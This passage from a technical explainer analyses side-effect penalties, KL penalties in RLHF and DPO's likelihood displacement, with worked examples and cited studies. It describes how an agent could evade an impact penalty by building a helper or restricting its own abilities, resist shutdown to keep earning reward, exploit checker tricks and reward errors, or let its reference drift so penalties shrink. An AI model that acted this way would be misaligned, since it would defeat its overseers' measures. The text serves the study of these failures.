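| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the game with three boxes. The neural network could handle it and avoided about two thirds of the side effects, but it was less reliable than the exact method on every board where both ran.

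### When undoing an effect is right

The inaction baseline uses a reference agent that follows the default from the start of the episode, so it gives the agent a reason to close the front door and to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, separate the two cases by the effect's role in the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should undo it. Saving the vase was the purpose of the task, so the agent should not undo that. The stepwise baseline doesn't encourage the agent to undo either effect.

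Vika proposes leaving this distinction to the task reward. The designer would reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt. If each of those steps brings a reward of 4 and a penalty of 3, the agent scores higher by keeping the vase safe. If rewards are rare, the designer could instead restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives one. The baseline then includes the rescued vase, so putting it back on the belt would count as a deviation.

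Lindner and colleagues have three objections to rewarding the agent in every state where the task is done. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage in those states. Some tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task also has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal diagram to find the consequences of reaching the goal, and protecting only those consequences from offsetting. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a clear goal.

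### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines compare the agent's effects with those of doing nothing, which some agents cannot safely do. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley describe the opposite danger, that the agent may take its hands off the wheel because the baseline makes this the least disruptive option. Comparing with inaction since the start doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

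A designer could replace the no-op with a safer default, such as following the road, but someone has to work it out for each kind of task. Lindner and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem for any task that needs continuous control.

Inaction can also be a poor baseline where small causes have large effects. If any movement by the agent eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a world very different from the baseline, and a strict penalty stops the agent from moving. Lowering the penalty's weight lets it move, but may also let it do real damage, because the penalty is the same for a hurricane as for a change in the clouds. The problem is worse for a more capable agent, which can foresee more of its effects. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over disturbances that the agent did not cause, instead of comparing two exact histories.

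The penalty's weight is hard to set. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. But the range of weights that are both safe and useful may be narrow, and lowering the weight in fixed steps can skip it. In SafeLife's navigation levels, where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64.0% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

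If a penalty measures the wrong thing, changing its weight won't fix it. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste it releases. It will choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. The same penalty would discourage it from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

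Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, show a penalty preventing a rescue. In their gridworld, a person is trapped inside a large vat, and the agent can free them only by smashing it. The average results in one layout were:

| Reward | Vats left intact | People rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Task and side-effect penalty | 99.7% | 0.3% |
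| Task, penalty and a reward for the other's wellbeing | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The first agent rescued people only because the vat stood on its shortest route. When Tong and colleagues moved the vat to the side, the agent rescued nobody. The penalty preserved vats, which is what it measured. The designers had to add a separate reward to make the agent save people.

### Helpers outside the penalty

An agent could also lower the measurement while its actual effect on the world grows. AUP measures how well the agent itself could achieve the auxiliary goals. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact measures himself, argued that an agent could build a helper whose abilities this calculation would leave out.

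His smaller example, in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, has a robot that must press a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can go anywhere from then on. The designer does not want the robot to gain that power, so the auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. The robot starts two moves from the nearest teleporter.

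The robot needs two moves to reach a teleporter and one to jump to the red button, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the auxiliary goal is worth 0.9³ = 0.73. A step closer would raise this to 0.81 and incur a penalty of 0.08 times the weight. A step away would also incur a penalty. If the weight is high, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from a teleporter. Suppose this takes 20 turns.

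Now suppose that the robot can build a second robot in 5 turns from parts lying nearby.

| Plan | Turns to the blue button | Discounted task reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Build a helper that teleports | 8 | 0.43 | 0 |

The robot pays nothing while it builds, because its own quickest route to the red button stays the same. After that it takes no-ops for ever. With the stepwise baseline, each later penalty is |Q(s, no-op) − Q(s, no-op)|, which is zero whatever the helper does. The helper walks to a teleporter and presses the blue button. (Armstrong counts a press by either robot. If the first robot had to be there in person, the helper could carry it.)

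The first robot can also give up some of its own power to keep the measurement steady. If the penalty counts only gains in ability, the helper can dismantle the first robot. If it counts losses too, the helper can promise to press the red button in the right number of turns whenever the first robot asks, and then dismantle the first robot. The first robot's measured ability stays the same because it could ask, even though it never does.

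A second post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, shows that the agent doesn't need a helper. Suppose the direct route to the blue button passes close to a red one, and a penalty for gains in ability keeps the robot away. If the robot first disables its own steering, it can walk straight past the red button without becoming able to reach it. Armstrong argues that an agent can evade any penalty that depends on its future abilities by restricting those abilities.

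Rollouts make this harder if the designer uses them consistently. If the rollouts follow some policy other than inaction, the robot can program its helper to behave while the robot follows that policy and to act freely otherwise. The robot then releases the helper by doing nothing. But if the rollouts also use inaction, the helper cannot tell the simulation from reality, and the comparison works much like the inaction baseline from then on.

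Using a helper works less well against that baseline. Armstrong found that a helper could still gain more power than the penalty would allow the agent itself, but could not get around a penalty for lost abilities. Relative reachability, which usually penalizes only losses, is therefore weakened less than AUP, which was also meant to stop the agent from gaining power. The trick is also limited because the helper's abilities count as the agent's own if the agent can give it orders, so the agent has to give up some control over a powerful helper to benefit from it.

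Turner accepted the argument and called the gap between an agent's measured and actual power the main open challenge for impact measures. He proposed using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. A helper that kept the agent from getting better at its task would then defeat the purpose of building one. Armstrong replied with a helper that holds the agent back for one turn if the agent finishes building it on time, but not if the agent finishes a turn late. Building without a break and pausing for a turn then have the same expected value, so no step of the construction is penalized. Turner thought the problem had survived enough repairs to give some evidence that it was hard, but he expected a better design to solve it.

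Another reader suggested removing the no-op term, which lets the agent escape the penalty, but noticed that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. The formula treats a person the same as a helper. This reader thought a robust penalty would need to include facts about the particular world and who is responsible for what in it. Turner disagreed, arguing that simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

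Armstrong argues this with worked examples and mathematics, and the argument requires an agent that can build and program another agent. The gridworld agents described above could not build or program other agents.

### Tests on language-model agents

Researchers have rarely trained language-model agents with penalties of this kind. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers mostly test finished agents for risky actions or use separate programs to block such actions. One such program stops actions that would be hard to reverse.

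Overman and Bayati apply an AUP-style penalty while an agent is running. The agent proposes several actions and scores each one. A group of overseers, which can be smaller models, scores them too, and the system picks the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. After each step, the system adjusts the weight:

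λ_new = λ + η(loss − α)

The loss records whether something went wrong, α is the failure rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 1 and α = 0.1, a failure raises λ by 0.9 and a safe step lowers it by 0.1, so nine safe steps cancel one failure. Because these updates adjust the weight, the designer no longer has to guess it.

On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that count unethical acts, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving the agent's reward. On software repair tasks, weaker overseers held back a stronger agent that the researchers had deliberately made hostile. In both tests the failure rate came close to the chosen target. Overman and Bayati prove that the rate will come close to the target in the long run, but the proof assumes that enough caution eventually eliminates harm. That assumption fails when the agent's default action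 is dangerous, such as doing nothing in a moving car. The method also compares each action with the default in the current state, so it can miss damage that earlier actions have made inevitable, unless an overseer looks further ahead.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that language-model agents sometimes caused harm by doing one another favours that nobody had reviewed. A penalty for side effects made this harm less frequent but did not eliminate it.

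### What each baseline prevents and permits

The table assumes a deviation measure that can tell small effects from large ones.

| Baseline | Prevents | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Putting the rescued vase back; leaving the door open | Taking the sushi from the person; killing new growth |
| Inaction since the start | Taking the sushi; leaving the door open | Putting the vase back; damage that inaction would also have caused |
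| Inaction since the start, with pay for every step the task stays done | Taking the sushi; leaving the door open; usually putting the vase back | Resisting shutdown to go on earning; ignoring other damage if the pay is high |
| Stepwise inaction | Taking the sushi; putting the vase back | Dropping a vase that breaks later; building a powerful helper |
| Stepwise inaction with inaction rollouts | Taking the sushi; putting the vase back; dropping the vase, if the penalty is high enough | Leaving the door open after paying for it; building a helper with somewhat limited power |

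## Can a language model earn reward from its penalty for leaving the reference model?

A KL penalty keeps a language model close to a fixed copy of itself, much as a side-effect penalty keeps a robot's surroundings close to a baseline. The exact divergence between the two models is never negative, so the best a model can do is avoid the penalty. But training programs estimate the divergence from text the model has written, and some ways of generating that text let the estimate fall below zero, which turns the penalty into a bonus. A model can also behave badly while its true divergence is tiny.

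### From the divergence to the training reward

For an answer y, the training reward is

R(y) = r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where r(y) is the ordinary reward, β is the penalty's weight, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to the answer. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the program can calculate the penalty token by token. It relies on samples because the exact divergence is a sum over every possible answer.

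The exact divergence cannot be negative, because log x is never greater than x − 1:

−D(π‖π_ref) = Σ π log(π_ref/π) ≤ Σ π(π_ref/π − 1) = Σ π_ref − Σ π = 0

A single sampled token can still contribute a negative amount. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the reference gives it 0.4, the token contributes log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69. With β = 0.1, a hundred such tokens add 6.9 to the reward.

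This does no harm if the program draws each token from the model's own full distribution. A model that gives one token less probability must give others more, and the program then draws those others more often. If the other tokens share 0.8 under the model and 0.6 under the reference, in the same proportions, the average contribution is

0.2 · log(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.6) = −0.14 + 0.23 = 0.09

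### How the penalty becomes a bonus

Now suppose that the program draws tokens from some other distribution μ. The average contribution becomes

Σ μ log(π/π_ref) = D(μ‖π_ref) − D(μ‖π)

This is negative whenever μ is closer to the reference than to the model in training.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL, its library for training language models, describes two settings that can turn the penalty into a reward. One is top-k sampling, in which the program draws only from the k most probable tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the reference gives each of the top two tokens a probability of 0.4. The model lowers both to 0.2 and spreads the remaining 0.6 thinly over thousands of other tokens. The program never draws those other tokens, so every token it draws adds −0.69 to the estimated divergence. The exact divergence is 0.38 per token (if both models divide the remainder in the same proportions).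 Over a hundred tokens with β = 0.1, the penalty should lower the model's reward by 3.8, but it raises it by 6.9.

The text has not changed, because the program still picks each of the two tokens half the time. The model could go much further. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it could lower the probability of each of the top two to about 0.00002 and still keep them just above the rest. The bonus over a hundred tokens would then be about 99.

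The other setting is a forced minimum length, which makes the program ignore the end-of-text token until the answer is long enough. The model can put 90% of its probability on that token, which the program will not draw, and scale all the others down tenfold. If the reference gives the end token almost no probability, each token drawn contributes about −2.3. (The FAQ describes the model as giving the end token a very low probability and the others high ones, but that would make the contributions positive.)

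Hugging Face warns, without giving measurements, that exploiting such a bug can be much easier for a model than learning the task, and that the bonus can be much larger than the real reward. It is also not obvious how training would find the exploit, because reinforcing a token for its bonus makes that token more probable, which shrinks the bonus. More likely, the model would learn to steer towards passages where its estimates are already negative, because earlier tokens also receive credit for what follows them.

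A post on Hugging Face's forum, *Unstable PPO training*, shows how negative the estimate can get. The user was training a small model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, when the program reported a divergence of −5,529.82 and warned that the generation settings might be wrong. The run then failed with invalid numbers. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the failure, and setting a minimum length did not help. But the program had also reported an average ratio of about 2.4 quadrillion between the model's new and old probabilities, so the run may have broken down numerically and isn't clear evidence that the model had learned to collect a bonus.

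### Sampling settings and current software

The FAQ recommends sampling from the full distribution:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| do_sample | True | Draws tokens at random |
| top_k | 0 | Does not limit the number of candidate tokens |
| top_p | 1.0 | Does not drop the least probable tokens |
| min_length | −1 | Lets the model end its answer at any point |

It also advises keeping the measured divergence between 0 and 10, and says that these settings usually avoid trouble.

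Current versions of TRL make this failure harder to trigger by accident. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the trainer now defaults to a top_k of 0, a top_p of 1.0 and a β of 0. With β at 0, it doesn't load a reference model. If a developer turns the penalty on, the trainer uses an estimate that cannot be negative. Developers can still override the sampling settings.

The PPO program, which TRL now classes as experimental, subtracts an estimate of the divergence that can be negative, with a default weight of 0.05. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists no top-k or minimum-length option. It advises developers to check that the total reward keeps rising, but this is a poor test for this failure because a growing bonus also raises the total. The program also records the task score and the divergence separately, so a rising total with a flat score and a negative divergence would reveal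 the problem.

A mismatch can also arise with ordinary settings. Many developers generate text with a fast separate program such as vLLM, whose probabilities differ slightly from the training program's because of rounding and hardware. TRL corrects the main learning step for this by default, and an optional setting corrects the KL estimate by multiplying it by π/μ. The product has the right average if μ can produce every token, which top-k sampling prevents. In the two-token example, this correction would change the average contribution from −0.69 to −0.28, which is still a bonus.

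### Three ways to estimate the divergence

Write δ for π_ref/π, the reference's probability for a sampled answer or token divided by the model's. The researcher John Schulman described three estimators in 2020:

- k1 = −log δ
- k2 = ½(log δ)²
- k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

The first is the estimate used so far. The other two are never negative. The average of δ over the model's own samples is 1, so the extra term in k3, δ − 1, averages zero, and k3 has the same average as k1. k3 usually varies less from sample to sample than k1 when the two models are close.

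In the earlier example, the reference gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and the model has moved to 90% and 10%. The exact divergence is 0.37.

| Estimator | First answer | Second answer | Average over the model's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

An accurate estimate of the penalty does not guarantee that the penalty will push the model in the right direction during training. This applies even to k3, which looks like the best choice in this comparison because its average is right and it can never add to the reward.

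### In the reward or in the loss

A developer can put the estimate in the reward, where the program treats it as a plain number, so the learning step is (r − βk)∇log π. Or they can put it in the loss, the quantity that the program minimizes directly, and let the program calculate how a small change in the weights would change the estimate. The correct step for reducing the divergence follows the average of

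log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π

k1 gives exactly the correct step when it is in the reward, but in the loss it gives only ∇log π, which does not depend on the reference model and averages to zero. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k2 in the loss gives the same average step as k1 in the reward, as long as the samples come from the current model. They also show that k3 in the loss gives (1 − δ)∇log π, which is close to the correct step only while the two models are similar.

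In the two-answer example, the average push on the log odds of the first answer, for β = 1, is:

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.20 towards the reference | 0 |
| k2 | 0.10 away from the reference | 0.20 towards the reference |
| k3 | 0.20 away from the reference | 0.40 towards the reference |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty drives the model further from the reference. The second answer has become too rare, and k3 imposes a large penalty of 2.39 whenever the model gives it, so reinforcement makes it rarer still. With k1, the second answer earns a bonus of 1.61, which makes it more common again. A model can exploit k1's negative values under top-k sampling, but when sampling is correct, the same values move it back toward the reference. Replacing them with positive numbers removes both the bonus and this correction.

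When k3 is used in the loss, it pushes in the right direction but with the wrong strength when the two models' probabilities are far apart. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.001, the correct multiplier is log 900, or 6.8, but k3 gives just under 1. The penalty is therefore weak when the model writes things the reference would almost never write. If the model gives a token 0.005 and the reference gives it 0.5, the correct multiplier is −4.6, but k3 gives −99, which can destabilize training.

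### What happened in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested these combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers and values of β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value of β. The PPO program in TRL still offers k3 in the reward, and its documentation quotes the view that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

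With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at some weights for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. When Shah and colleagues updated Qwen four times on each batch of answers instead of once, it collapsed at every weight. Liu and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training it without a penalty. Both results fit the theory, since a term that averages zero adds noise without keeping the model near the reference, and noise destabilizes some runs more than others.

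The other two combinations were stable. At β = 0.05 the accuracies were:

| Test | Qwen, k1 in reward | Qwen, k3 in loss | Llama, k1 in reward | Llama, k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 64.0% | 61.3% | 48.1% | 41.9% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH²) | 36.4% | 33.7% | 22.6% | 19.3% |
| College physics | 50.8% | 42.9% | 67.1% | 61.5% |
| College chemistry | 43.1% | 37.3% | 51.6% | 51.2% |
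| College biology | 64.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% | 78.7% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage of k1 to its unbiased learning step, but some of the advantage may come from the strength of the penalty. Accuracy fell as β rose, and the same β restrains a model by different amounts under k1 and k3. Qwen trained with k3 at β = 0.05 scored within two percentage points of Qwen trained with k1 at β = 0.1 on all five tests.

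When Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 in the loss, the model trained with k2 stayed closer to the reference, and its rewards and answer lengths varied less. Some software has adopted the correction. For example, nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* describes options that report k1 or k3 but train with the gradient of k2.

Shah and colleagues also tested training on answers from a version of the model several updates old, a common way to save time. None of the four combinations is exactly right in this setting. Training was unstable without a penalty. A small penalty (β = 0.005) stabilized it, but only with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

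### How much a correct penalty can prevent

Even a correctly calculated penalty only makes bad behaviour more expensive. Lambert, in *Regularization*, derives the policy that scores highest under a KL penalty:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose a checking program gives a reward of 1 both to correct answers and to answers that use some trick, and the reference model uses the trick once in a million answers. On a hard question where every other answer earns 0, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of using the trick by exp(1/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. With β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, and the policy uses the trick in 2.2% of its answers. With β = 0.05, it uses the trick in 99.8%.

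Developers of reasoning models often use far smaller weights. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the same value in a sample configuration for such models. At that weight, using the trick every time incurs a penalty of only 0.001 × log(1,000,000), or about 0.014, and earns a reward of 1. The penalty may still stabilize training, but it will not stop a model from cheating the checker.

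Early programs adjusted the weight automatically. Lambert describes the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019, in the first work to apply RLHF to language models:

β_new = β(1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

The controller raises β by up to 2% per update when the estimated divergence is above the target, and lowers it by 2% when the estimate is negative. Lowering β shrinks the bonus from a negative estimate, but it also weakens the penalty for leaving the reference model. TRL has since removed its version of the controller.

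### Rare errors with enormous rewards

In the example of the trick, the model had to move far from the reference to gain much. If errors in the reward can be large enough, it hardly has to move at all. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise.

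Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction is to choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t. This adds about c or more to the average. The cost in divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t)/P(X > t)]

The table shows the penalty for raising the average reward by at least 10. The reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

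| Threshold t | Share of answers raised above t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward's error has a heavy tail, the model can gain the same reward by exploiting larger errors less often, which shrinks its divergence from the reference model towards zero. Its other answers stay almost the same as the reference model's, so if true value is light-tailed, the average true value ends up no higher than before training. The model can't do this when the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then lowering the penalty's weight, β, can raise the average true value without limit.

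Independence is a strong condition, and they give an example where it fails. Suppose errors occur only in answers of middling quality. Selecting for the highest measured rewards then yields almost entirely middling answers with large errors, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

They tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. Each model scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one also scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, too little to justify the divergence. The search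 could cover only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and later reward models may differ.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalty would more likely let both the reward and the divergence grow. They worry more about programs that hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler's controller did. Once the reward from errors is large, a model that must stay within a fixed divergence loses less reward by giving up quality than by exploiting errors less often.

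A bounded reward removes the problem of heavy tails, and the 0-or-1 reward from a checking program is bounded. But bounding the reward can introduce an error if the true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with a bounded reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### A reference that only predicts good behaviour

A language model trained to predict human text only estimates what people would write, so it may not be the trustworthy standard we have so far assumed the reference model to be. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the reference is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, a KL penalty can fail to control a sufficiently advanced agent.

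Suppose a trusted person would never follow some harmful plan. If the reference were the person's own policy, it would give the plan a probability of zero, and the penalty for following it would be infinite. A predictor with no data on the person in this situation can't rule the plan out. If it gives a weight of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that the person follows the plan, then it gives every sequence of actions at least a thousandth of the probability that the plan gives it. The total divergence for following the plan is therefore at most log 1,000, or about 6.9, however long the plan lasts. With β = 0.1, the total penalty is at most 0.69, while the agent can go on collecting reward.

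Cohen and colleagues say that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show this failure exactly, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the theory was plausibly relevant in practice. They propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", but this alternative remains theoretical. A better predictor would shrink the problem in familiar situations, but an agent looking for reward can seek out unfamiliar ones.

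### When the reference moves

Penalizing a model for leaving a fixed reference also discourages good changes. Some developers therefore replace the reference with a more recent copy of the model during training. Liu and colleagues report that ProRL eliminated the performance loss caused by the penalty by periodically resetting the reference. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the gap with training that uses no penalty. TRL has an optional setting that moves the reference 60% of the way towards the current model every 512 steps.

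A complete reset brings the penalty to zero without the model giving up anything it has learned. If the model reaches the best policy for its current reference before each reset, then after n periods it follows

π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(n·r(y)/β)

where π_0 is the original reference. This is the same policy that a fixed reference would give with a weight of β/n. In the example of the trick, with β = 0.1, the model uses it in 2.2% of answers by the end of the first period and in 99.8% by the end of the second. At each reset the measured divergence returns to zero, so a developer who watches only that number will not see how far the model has moved in total.

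The reset can also make the trick harder to remove. Once the reference uses it in almost every answer, the model incurs a penalty for dropping it, even if the developer has repaired the checker. The stepwise baseline for side effects has the same weakness.

Ordinary training does not reward a model for moving the reference, because each answer earns credit only for its own reward and penalty. An agent that planned across resets could gain by drifting early to make its later penalties smaller. Developers can keep the benefit of resets and still detect drift by also measuring the divergence from the original model, which requires a second copy. They can also test each new reference for reward hacking before adopting it.

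## Why can preference training make the preferred answer less likely?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model to widen the margin between a preferred answer and a rejected one. The margin can grow while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. In one experiment, training a model to refuse dangerous requests cut its refusal rate on them by more than half.

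### How the margin grows

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best policy under a KL penalty, π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

where the constant is the same for every answer to a given question. They also assume that people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The constant cancels in the subtraction, so a developer can skip the reward model and train the language model directly to minimize

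loss = −log σ(βM)

M = log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))

The margin M is the preferred answer's gain in log probability minus the rejected answer's gain. Suppose both answers have a log probability of −10 under the reference model, and training moves the preferred one to −12 and the rejected one to −20. The margin is then (−12 + 10) − (−20 + 10) = 8. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. Other changes give the same result:

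| | Preferred | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −12 | −20 | 8 | 0.37 |
| Preferred stays the same | −10 | −18 | 8 | 0.37 |
| Preferred rises | −8 | −16 | 8 | 0.37 |

When both answers become less likely, the preferred one keeps about a seventh of its probability, and the pair's combined probability falls by 93%. Probabilities add up to one, so other answers must gain what these two lose. Those answers may be paraphrases of the preferred one or mean the opposite, and the training loss is the same either way.

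This differs from sabotage because the rejected answer is a penalty, not a comparator, and the designer wants it to fall. The fall in the preferred answer also reduces the margin. If that answer had stayed at −10 while the rejected one fell to −20, the margin would have been 10 instead of 8. But the margin still grows when the preferred answer falls by 2 and the rejected one falls by 10, so the objective allows both to fall. Preventing the model from lowering the rejected answer would defeat the purpose of the training, so the designer has to protect the preferred answer instead.

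### Why similar answers fall together

Each learning step follows g⁺ − g⁻, where g⁺ and g⁻ are the changes to the model's weights that would make the preferred and rejected answers more likely. A small step changes the preferred answer's log probability roughly in proportion to

g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻

The first part is never negative. The second is large when the same changes to the weights make both answers more likely. If g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (3, 2), a step of size 1 changes the preferred answer by 1 − 3 = −2 and the rejected one by 3 − 13 = −10, the same falls as in the example.

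Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in preferred answers likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They produced both kinds by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
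|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | "yes" and other spellings of it |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

(The figures are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts.)

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose the model represents each word by two numbers, one for how negative it is and one for how common it is as a short reply. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels the negative meaning they share and leaves (−1, 1), the vector for "Yes". Part of the learning step changes each word's score by its product with this difference, which is 2 for "Yes", 0 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Another part raises "No" directly, but it may be too small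 to offset the gain for "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected answers. Then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺

When models were trained on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data, a higher score predicted a larger fall in the likelihood of the preferred answers. In the sets with the lowest scores, the preferred answers became more likely. Similar wording between the two answers in a pair, an earlier proposed cause, did not predict the falls.

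### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. The chat models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

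After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests the models had not seen. Lowering the probability of one refusal had made refusals in general less likely. The models had not become less safe in exchange for being more useful, because the training did not reward helpfulness.

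Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Most of these pairs matched a refusal with a compliant answer. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the fall back. Adding a term that rewards the preferred answer's likelihood also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

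The filter discards most of the data, and Razin and colleagues did not test whether it helps with ordinary instructions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that similar pairs still contain useful information. They try small random changes to the model's weights and favour those that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. This replaces the subtraction with two separate conditions, so a large fall in the rejected answer's probability cannot make up for a fall in the preferred answer's. They report better results than existing methods on several model families.

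### Harmless and useful falls

*MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument that some fall in the preferred answer's probability is to be expected. Averaged over answers drawn from the reference model, log(π/π_ref) equals the negative KL divergence −D(π_ref‖π), which is never positive. For example, if a model moves from giving two answers 50% each to giving them 90% and 10%, this average is −0.51. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers are typical of what it writes, and almost any later change lowers their average log probability. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped that fine-tuning.

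A few words can also cause a large fall in an answer's probability. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured how DPO changed the log probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned to each token in its training answers. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest fall in each answer was typically around 10. A fall of 10 in one token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, even if the other tokens' probabilities stay the same. Im and colleagues think this explains how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred answers less likely.

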